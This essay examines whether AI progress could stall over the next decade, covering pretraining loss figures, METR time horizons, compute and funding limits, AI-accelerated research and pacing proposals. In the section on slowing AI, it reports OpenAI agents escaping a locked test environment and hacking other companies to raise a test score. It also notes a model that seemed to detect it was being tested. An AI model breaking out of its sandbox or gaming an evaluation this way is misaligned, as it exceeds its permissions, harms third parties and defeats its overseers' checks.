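In late 2024 many people in the industry believed that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing large improvements. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) reviewed reports that larger training runs had given disappointing results. Most accounts blamed a shortage of good text to train on, but Redwood thought the public evidence fitted another explanation equally well, that more text of reasonable quality didn't help much. The two largest known runs, for xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's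 GPT-4.5, had produced models that didn't seem dramatically better than ones trained with far less computing power.

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess whether AI progress was levelling off, because laboratories kept their models' pretraining losses secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text or code it has never seen. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Anthropic published figures for its own models twelve days later.

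OpenAI's loss for GPT-4o was 0.904, and for an unreleased model from November 2026 it was 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and measures loss per fragment, as is usual, the first model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 40% and the second about 48%. Even a modest gain per fragment matters because a program contains thousands of fragments.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
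|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(The two companies measured loss on different material, so an Anthropic loss can't be set against an OpenAI one. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings.)

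The claim that AI progress had hit a wall had some basis. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for GPT-4.5. The loss of Anthropic's models was flat for a shorter time, across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025.

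They were wrong to suppose that AI would stop improving as a result. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't measure such a gain because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains, it "does not depend on the second stage of training". GPT-4.5 likewise predicted code better than o3 but was the weaker model. Its bigger training run did still lower the loss in early 2025, which is evidence that there was never a complete wall, though the improvement evidently wasn't worth the price.

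The stall ended in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

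AI itself does not seem to be improving seven times as fast now. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one that METR compiles starts rising faster in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. A model can do better on a test because it predicts better or because it makes better use of long written reasoning. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025, then more from prediction in 2026. In that case, test scores could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then plunged. METR labels such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, but this explanation fits the table well.

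The loss might also have dropped so suddenly because OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall should ease off once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems account for the whole drop, and Anthropic's separate measurements, which also fell in 2026, are a further reason for doubt.

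Anthropic's loss has fallen much more slowly. It went from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell by another 0.025 in the seven months to the unreleased November model, roughly twice as fast. Part of that speed-up may come from dating released models by their release and unreleased ones by when they existed inside the company, which is earlier in a model's life. An unreleased Anthropic model from August already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which reached customers later.

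In Ge and colleagues' second model, the base technology slows permanently after November 2024, much as talk of a wall implied. The loss curves show that it had stalled at OpenAI by then, but it sped up again fifteen months later. A software company that had planned around the stall would have been surprised twice, first by reasoning models and then when pretraining recovered.

### Slower progress on real work

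The best counter-evidence comes from inside the AI companies. Naam compared two estimates of models' time horizons at 80% success. The first converts a model's score on Epoch's index into the horizon METR would be expected to find. The second uses data OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the first estimate was 33 times the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's.

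The gap is even wider when the companies' figures are compared with the best model available on 1 September. Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for that date, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's real horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate of Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did.

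These ratios compare real data with a converted figure, since nobody has measured the 26.7 hours directly. The growth comparison covers a few months at one company. But error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and other evidence also suggests a gap. When Hong tested models against Epoch's standard for employees, the two at the top of Epoch's index were among those that failed.

METR would expect much of the gap in level. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and it times people who are new to the material. A task that METR counts as two hours would take less time, possibly much less, for an employee who knows the company's code. METR also found that models' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

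Requiring 80% success magnifies the effect of any extra source of failure. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was 25 minutes. If 15% of requests in a real office failed whatever their length, because the instructions were unclear or a file was missing, GPT-5 would need to succeed on about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's type of curve puts its horizon at that level below five minutes, and a 15% failure rate of this kind would be fairly ordinary. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

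A constant handicap like this would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. METR has found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work, even though the horizons themselves differ greatly. So slower growth needs a separate explanation, and there are two good candidates.

Developers have improved AI most where a computer can check the answer. Epoch gives this warning about its own results because the three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far those gains carry over to work that is harder to score. If they carry over only partly, benchmark scores will keep rising faster than performance on real work.

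The other explanation is that people change what they ask for. An engineer whose assistant has become reliable at small repairs starts giving it larger and vaguer jobs. The assistant's success rate may then stay flat even though it is doing much more, just as a good surgeon who takes on harder cases may have a survival rate no better than a mediocre surgeon's. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI or Google would have to give old and new models the same set of real tasks and publish both results.

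Naam's numbers are somewhat reassuring for software companies, but they suggest a delay of less than ten years. If agents can do only 12 minutes of messy work at 80% success, and that time doubles every seven months, METR's old rate, they would reach a full eight-hour day in a little over three years. If it doubled only once a year, they would get there in a little over five.

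## What could stop AI progress?

That three-to-five-year timeline depends on AI developers continuing to get more computing power, more useful data and better training methods. Any of these could run short. It matters to a software company whether a shortage would stop AI progress or just slow it, because a slowdown would only postpone the threat.

### How much depends on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tied METR's time horizons to computing power in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from one equation:

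h = F(A · C)

Here h is an AI model's time horizon and C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A measures how efficiently the training methods use those operations, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Researchers call the product A · C effective compute. F converts effective compute into a time horizon.

A second equation describes how quickly methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

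E is the computing power that developers spend on experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's computing power. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Together, their assumptions and this trend imply that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

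They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after spending growth slows.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same training methods at every size. Ten times the training compute made the horizon a little under three times as long. The gains shrank somewhat among the largest models. If that pattern holds generally, the delays would be longer, and reaching 50% success on one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

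By September 2026, AI could reportedly already complete tasks that take a person a working week. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach tasks that take a working month in spring 2027. If the starting point is the more cautious figure of 17 hours, it would reach them in autumn 2027. Both dates fall before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

The model also leaves researchers out of its second equation. This omission is important because it means that AI in the model can't speed up AI research, however capable it becomes. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. When they added human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published a follow-up note through METR on whether AI-driven research could become self-sustaining.

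In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seemed to contradict the emphasis on computing power when he wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, but a reply there pointed out that the very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

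Kaplan's statement is compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which better methods come from experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that can train a leading model with 10²⁶ operations doesn't need the world's biggest data centre, but it still needs many chips for the experiments that show how to do it.

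### Chips, power and building time

A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so the industry can't respond quickly to a shortage. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concluded that chips and electricity probably won't stop training runs from growing before 2030. On current trends, the largest run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, and the report estimated that chip production could support a run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

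Electricity is a tighter constraint. They expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and American construction to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would reach 1.2 gigawatts.

But the decade ends in 2036. If a training run used 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that figure doubled every year, a run in 2036 would need 640 gigawatts, more than the United States now uses on average. More efficient chips would help, but training runs can't keep growing at their recent rate for ten years. Growth may also slow before the power runs out. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that as models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating.

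Kaplan's disclosure makes this less alarming for AI developers, because Anthropic built some of the best models in the world without running into the limits that Bengio and colleagues describe. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so most of the Claude models of 2026 took at most five times as many. If Anthropic had followed the industry trend of quadrupling training compute every year, those models would have taken more than 60 times as many operations as GPT-4.

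### Investors withdrawing their money

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

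Capital spending had not yet fallen. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026) attributes about 93% of it, or roughly $108 billion, to data centres. However, customers placed most of those orders before the shares fell, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they will spend next.

If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would be affected quickly. In the third quarter it reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Without their money, it would have to cut its costs by about half.

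Losing half its computing power would return a company to the level it had only about six months earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Together, these increase computing power about 3.75-fold a year.

A longer funding shortage would matter more. If spending on computing power stopped growing in 2026 and stayed flat for ten years, better chips would still raise computing power 1.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is about 31% of the old growth rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a horizon that doubled every seven months would then double about every 23 months. Despite this severe slowdown, horizons would still be nearly 40 times as long after ten years, so a horizon of one working week would grow to about nine months.

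To keep computing power flat for the decade, spending would have to fall by a third every year, ending below 2% of its present level. (It wouldn't have to fall as far if the crash also made chipmakers cut their own research.) Even with flat computing power, AI would still improve somewhat in this model, because researchers could keep experimenting with the chips they had. Horizons would grow two- to sixfold over the ten years for values of β between 0.5 and 2, by a rough calculation from the paper's estimates. The definition of a plateau suggested earlier allows only 1.8-fold growth, which is three months of progress at METR's latest rate.

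A financing crash would slow AI progress, possibly by a great deal, but it is very unlikely to halt it. AI companies earn revenue from their own customers, and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits.

Investors could also leave, regardless of the stock market, if bigger models keep getting better but customers won't pay for the improvement. Spending on bigger models would then stop growing. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its size predicted, yet OpenAI discontinued it.

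### A shortage of useful data

AI models learn most of what they know about the world from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion fragments of high-quality text, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers already train on nearly that much. Video could add 100 to 1,000 times as many, but a frame of video contains much less meaning than a paragraph.

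Developers can also have AI write new training material. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which improved by playing against itself. A language model can reach a better answer by using more computing power on a problem. Its developer can then train the next model to give that answer immediately.

Training AI models on data generated by other models works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can throw out wrong answers. In other fields, errors can slip into the training data. The next model can learn those errors and add its own, so quality can fall from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse.

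Better selection of existing text also helps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text reduced the computing power needed for the same results by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

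This result is encouraging for developers, because those gains came from gathering, extracting and filtering text better, at a time when many people thought text was running out. It also means that pretraining depends heavily on a source of improvement that might end, since filtering can't help further once it has removed all the bad text. However, Patel and Han's models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than 10²⁶.

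A data shortage may slow AI's progress in some kinds of office work without slowing its progress in writing software. OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling quickly again in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of data, but OpenAI measured that loss on its own code. Developers can make and check new material most easily in programming, so the result is weak evidence about the supply of other data, such as records of how experienced managers handle a dispute with a supplier.

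### Work whose success is hard to check

Reinforcement learning has produced much of the improvement since 2024, and it needs a way to score the model's work. A computer can check that an agent refunded the right customer the right amount, but it can't easily check whether the agent's apology letter persuaded the customer to stay.

A developer can ask a second AI model to grade the letter. But the first model then learns to write letters that the second grades highly, and after enough training those letters may not be good ones. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the "Evaluation Problem" and think it could stall AI progress, including research done by AI. Researchers hope to train models that check work reliably even where there is no answer key, but Bengio and colleagues described this in February as "largely theoretical".

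The weak judgement that METR found in November fits this worry, but the newest models did better than those of a year earlier. Better pretraining can improve a model's judgement even if reinforcement learning doesn't. Real outcomes can also eventually be used as scores, such as when a customer renews or a forecast proves wrong, but waiting months for each one would make training very slow.

If reinforcement learning never carries over to such work, progress will be lopsided. AI will keep getting better at programming, bookkeeping and moving records, but it will improve much more slowly at handling exceptions and difficult people. As with today's models, that would do more to protect a vendor's seats than to protect the vendor from cheaper rivals.

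### Running out of new methods

Some of the largest improvements in training methods can happen only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two examples. In 2017 and 2018 developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2022 they corrected a mistaken rule about how large a model should be for the amount of text it learns from.

Genewein and colleagues think that many small changes have mattered more to AI progress than a few breakthroughs. If so, new methods are unlikely to run out all at once, but finding them may take more and more effort. They cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping chips improving at their traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

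Estimates of how fast training methods are improving differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16 or 60 times, depending on how one averages the results.

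| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in training compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models after pretraining, 2019–2025 | just under 2-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold (95% interval about 2 to 37) |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models on many benchmarks | about 6-fold |
| MIRI, median | The cheapest models to reach a known level | 16-fold |
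| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60-fold |

(The first figure assumes that Patel and Han's two gains multiply, which makes 44-fold over six years.)

MIRI measured how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls. For each level, it took the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less computing power than any before, then fitted a trend line to the amounts used. The first model to reach a level has often used far more computing power than necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers also know that the goal is achievable, and they can learn from the leader's publications and products. The author forecast a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with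 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Epoch instead asked how much of the improvement in frontier models came from better methods and how much from extra computing power. That split is what matters for a plateau, because followers could keep catching up extremely fast for a while after the frontier stopped moving, since their target would be fixed. Their progress would make AI much cheaper without making the best models more capable.

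Patel and Han's figure is low for different reasons. They left out reinforcement learning, and some methods hardly help small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. The gains from such methods grow with computing power. If training runs stopped growing, developers would stop getting these extra gains, and algorithmic progress would appear to have stopped too.

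### AI that speeds up AI research

Good ideas may be getting harder to find, but AI might find them faster than people can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that this is happening. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

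According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If both central estimates are right, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

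The public evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the other evidence is secret, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

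nostalgebraist offers a plausible rival explanation. Anthropic's speed-up looks much like the one OpenAI had a year earlier with its first reasoning models, so perhaps it was the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving late. Nobody gave coding agents the credit for OpenAI's, since they weren't good enough then. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had raised another possibility, that Anthropic made one unusually large increase in training compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

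That last finding is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the speed of progress can't stay doubled for long unless computing power grows faster. A rapid increase in the share of Anthropic's chips used for experiments might explain it. Otherwise, either nostalgebraist is right that the gain was one-time, or AI is doing something the model excludes.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better methods are only one part of that progress, so researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast. They also need experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess for today is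 about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

By the same reasoning, if AI's help stayed at tenfold, researchers would use up the easier ideas and progress would drift back towards its old pace. Progress can continue at double speed only if AI becomes more and more helpful. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Fully autonomous AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI's help with research turns out to be limited, progress will probably return to something like its 2024 speed, which was fast enough to worry software investors within two years.

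### Full stop or slowdown

Most of these problems would slow AI progress without stopping it. In Whitfill and colleagues' first equation, effective compute is the product of computing power and training methods, so it can keep growing through either one if the other stalls. Developers could still improve their methods if they ran short of chips, electricity or money, and they could still build bigger models if they ran short of data or ideas, though at worse value for money.

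Two of these shortages together could nearly stop progress. If computing power stayed flat and AI gave researchers no extra help, horizons might grow only two- to sixfold in ten years. For that to happen, spending would have to collapse and stay low year after year, and AI would have to prove far less useful to researchers than METR believes it already is.

AI progress could also stop completely if F, the rule that turns effective compute into ability, flattened. Neither more chips nor more efficient versions of the same methods would then help. Bengio and colleagues point out that the relationship between computing power and performance has held as models grew a millionfold, but that it is only an observed pattern and could break. Genewein and colleagues suggest two places where it might: today's systems don't keep learning after training as people do, and they may be unable to form new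 concepts because they learn mainly from human ones. Developers would then need to invent a different kind of AI, and they couldn't plan when that would happen.

A ceiling on forming new concepts would probably come too late to save a payroll company, since running a payroll requires only concepts people already have. A ceiling low enough to help would have to be very close to what today's models can do. The only direct hint of one is the tailing off among the largest Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and it shrank when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for how much text each model was trained on.

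## Could rules freeze the AI that software companies may use?

Technical limits seem unlikely to stop AI progress early enough to protect a payroll company, but a government could stop it by law, or AI developers could agree to go no further. Developers could also continue their research but withhold their strongest models from ordinary companies. By December 2026, several of the most influential people in AI had proposed slowing its progress, but none of their proposals would stop it for ten years.

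### Proposals to slow AI down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

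A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's statement of support places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

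Amodei wanted to start sooner. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, but added that "Progress will still seem fast". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the leading developers. They would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them, and give independent evaluators inside the company the kind of access employees have. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

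Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely.

The third proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, is to use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until people had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss is useful for this because it sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the riskier reinforcement learning begins.

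Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, which 机器之心 sets out in detail.

- **It ignores reinforcement learning.** A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.
- **It is cheap to distort.** A developer could change the last stage of pretraining, or train partly for some other objective, so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad test of ability usually means selling a worse product or lying.
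- **It could make AI less safe.** Developers would turn to smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify any mistake in how they score the model's work. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, bad behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The audit result is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was the model that most often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The point about reinforcement learning is much stronger, and Pachocki lists it among the problems with his own proposal. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

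### What it would take to get ten flat years

The employees' letter wouldn't slow AI progress by itself. Amodei's waiting period would, but AI would still improve quickly. Suppose a much stronger model arrived every three months and all work on its successor stopped for the next 90 days. Progress would then run at half speed, and time horizons would double about every seven months instead of every 3.6. METR measured that same seven-month rate for 2019 to 2025, when AI went from barely writing a paragraph to being capable enough to alarm software investors. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working during the wait with the models they already had.

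A limit on loss could last longer, since nobody knows when researchers will reach the milestone. But if OpenAI had promised in May 2024 not to let its loss fall below 0.90, it could still have released o3 eleven months later. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about four times the progress that the plateau defined earlier allows in a decade. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, so such a limit would constrain OpenAI more today, but it still wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning.

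A freeze imposed by rules could also end in a sudden jump in the AI that software companies may use. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit on loss but warns that developers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force. If the limit was lifted or broken, they could use all of those methods at once and return to something close to the original trend. There may be many such methods, because Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica.

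To stop AI from improving for ten years, a rule would have to limit what finished models can do, including models that developers use only internally. It would have to bind every developer in every country that could train a model above that limit, with inspectors to check, and stay in force through a decade of elections. Amodei's outline gives the government power to block training, which could become such a rule if officials blocked every model stronger than today's, though he does not intend that.

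Enforcement would also get harder every year, as models of the same ability took less computation to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, but most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, but even that would soon be too high. At the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, just under twofold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 2 × 10²³ in 2036, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A great many organisations could afford that.

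Larsen and colleagues therefore also want developers to limit progress in pretraining methods. This would be hard to police, because methods are ideas, and a small team can work on them using chips bought for something else.

### Stronger models that few people may use

Restricting access to AI is much easier than stopping research, and Anthropic already restricts access. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

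This restriction hardly matters for most software companies. A startup building a cheaper payroll system doesn't need help with viruses or break-ins, and Fable gives it the same model for ordinary programming. Restrictions have also been brief so far. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, but by June it had released Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss.

Developers' unreleased models are a more serious form of restricted access. Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 lists them, show how far these were ahead in 2026:

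| Month | Strongest model released that month | Unreleased model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

At Anthropic's recent pace, 6.9 points is about four months of progress. The gap grew each time, as one would expect if the company were starting to withhold its best work. But there are only three pairs of scores, and the next big release could close the gap. A released model overtook the unreleased one from August after only a month.

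### The argument that most companies will stop seeing progress

The programmer and blogger Steve Yegge predicts in *The Flat Curve Society* that this gap will become permanent. He posted the essay on Medium on 19 June 2026, after the US government had briefly shut off Fable. He expects AI to keep improving exponentially, but thinks that within two or three generations of models, governments will control the strongest models the way they control nuclear weapons. Most large companies would have no access, or access for only a few supervised staff. Everyone else would be left with models roughly as good as those of mid-2026, or perhaps one step better.

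Yegge gives another reason why progress might seem to stop. A company whose hardest problem is already easy for AI can't see the difference between that AI and a better model. He calls this the "demand horizon". There is also a "discernment horizon", beyond which people can't judge whether an answer is right, so they have no use for a model that gives harder answers.

From this he concludes that "SaaS is Back, Baby". The models that could easily replace most business software would be unavailable or too expensive. Companies had also learned that writing their own replacements could use up a year's AI budget in a few months, while subscription prices are predictable. But vendors also wouldn't get agents reliable enough to transform their own products.

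The two horizons are much less comforting for a software company than Yegge suggests. If a customer can't tell two models apart because the older one already handles all its problems, then the older one can probably do much of the work that the customer's employees do in rented software. The vendor would lose seats even if AI improved no further. And the discernment horizon matters less for software than for advice, since engineers can test a program they couldn't have written.

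The prediction about access hasn't come true so far. Between June and November, the best score of a released Claude model rose from 169.9 to 179.4, a rate of nearly 23 points a year, which is about the same as before. Yegge allowed for one higher class of model, so this rise doesn't refute him, but it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the public would get only small updates to fix odd behaviour.

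Open-weight models are also a problem for Yegge, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In June he put them about seven months behind the frontier. With that gap, a freeze on what American developers may sell would start to lose its effect within a year, unless open-weight models stalled too. Yegge thinks they would, because their developers need enormous computing power and governments can restrict the supply of chips. But Anthropic's fairly small training runs suggest that the "huge compute wall" he describes may be lower than he supposed.

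His argument about distillation (training one model on another's answers) is better. If outsiders can't use the strongest models, they can't distill them. Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Willison (2026), though Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models. A crackdown would slow open-weight developers, but they would still have their own research.

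Competition between laboratories also makes a voluntary freeze fragile. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held back their best models, any one of them could win customers by selling its own. They have reasons to cooperate, including fear of an accident, and in a White House accord they agreed to establish common safety standards. But agreeing to those standards is much easier than agreeing to give up ten years of sales.

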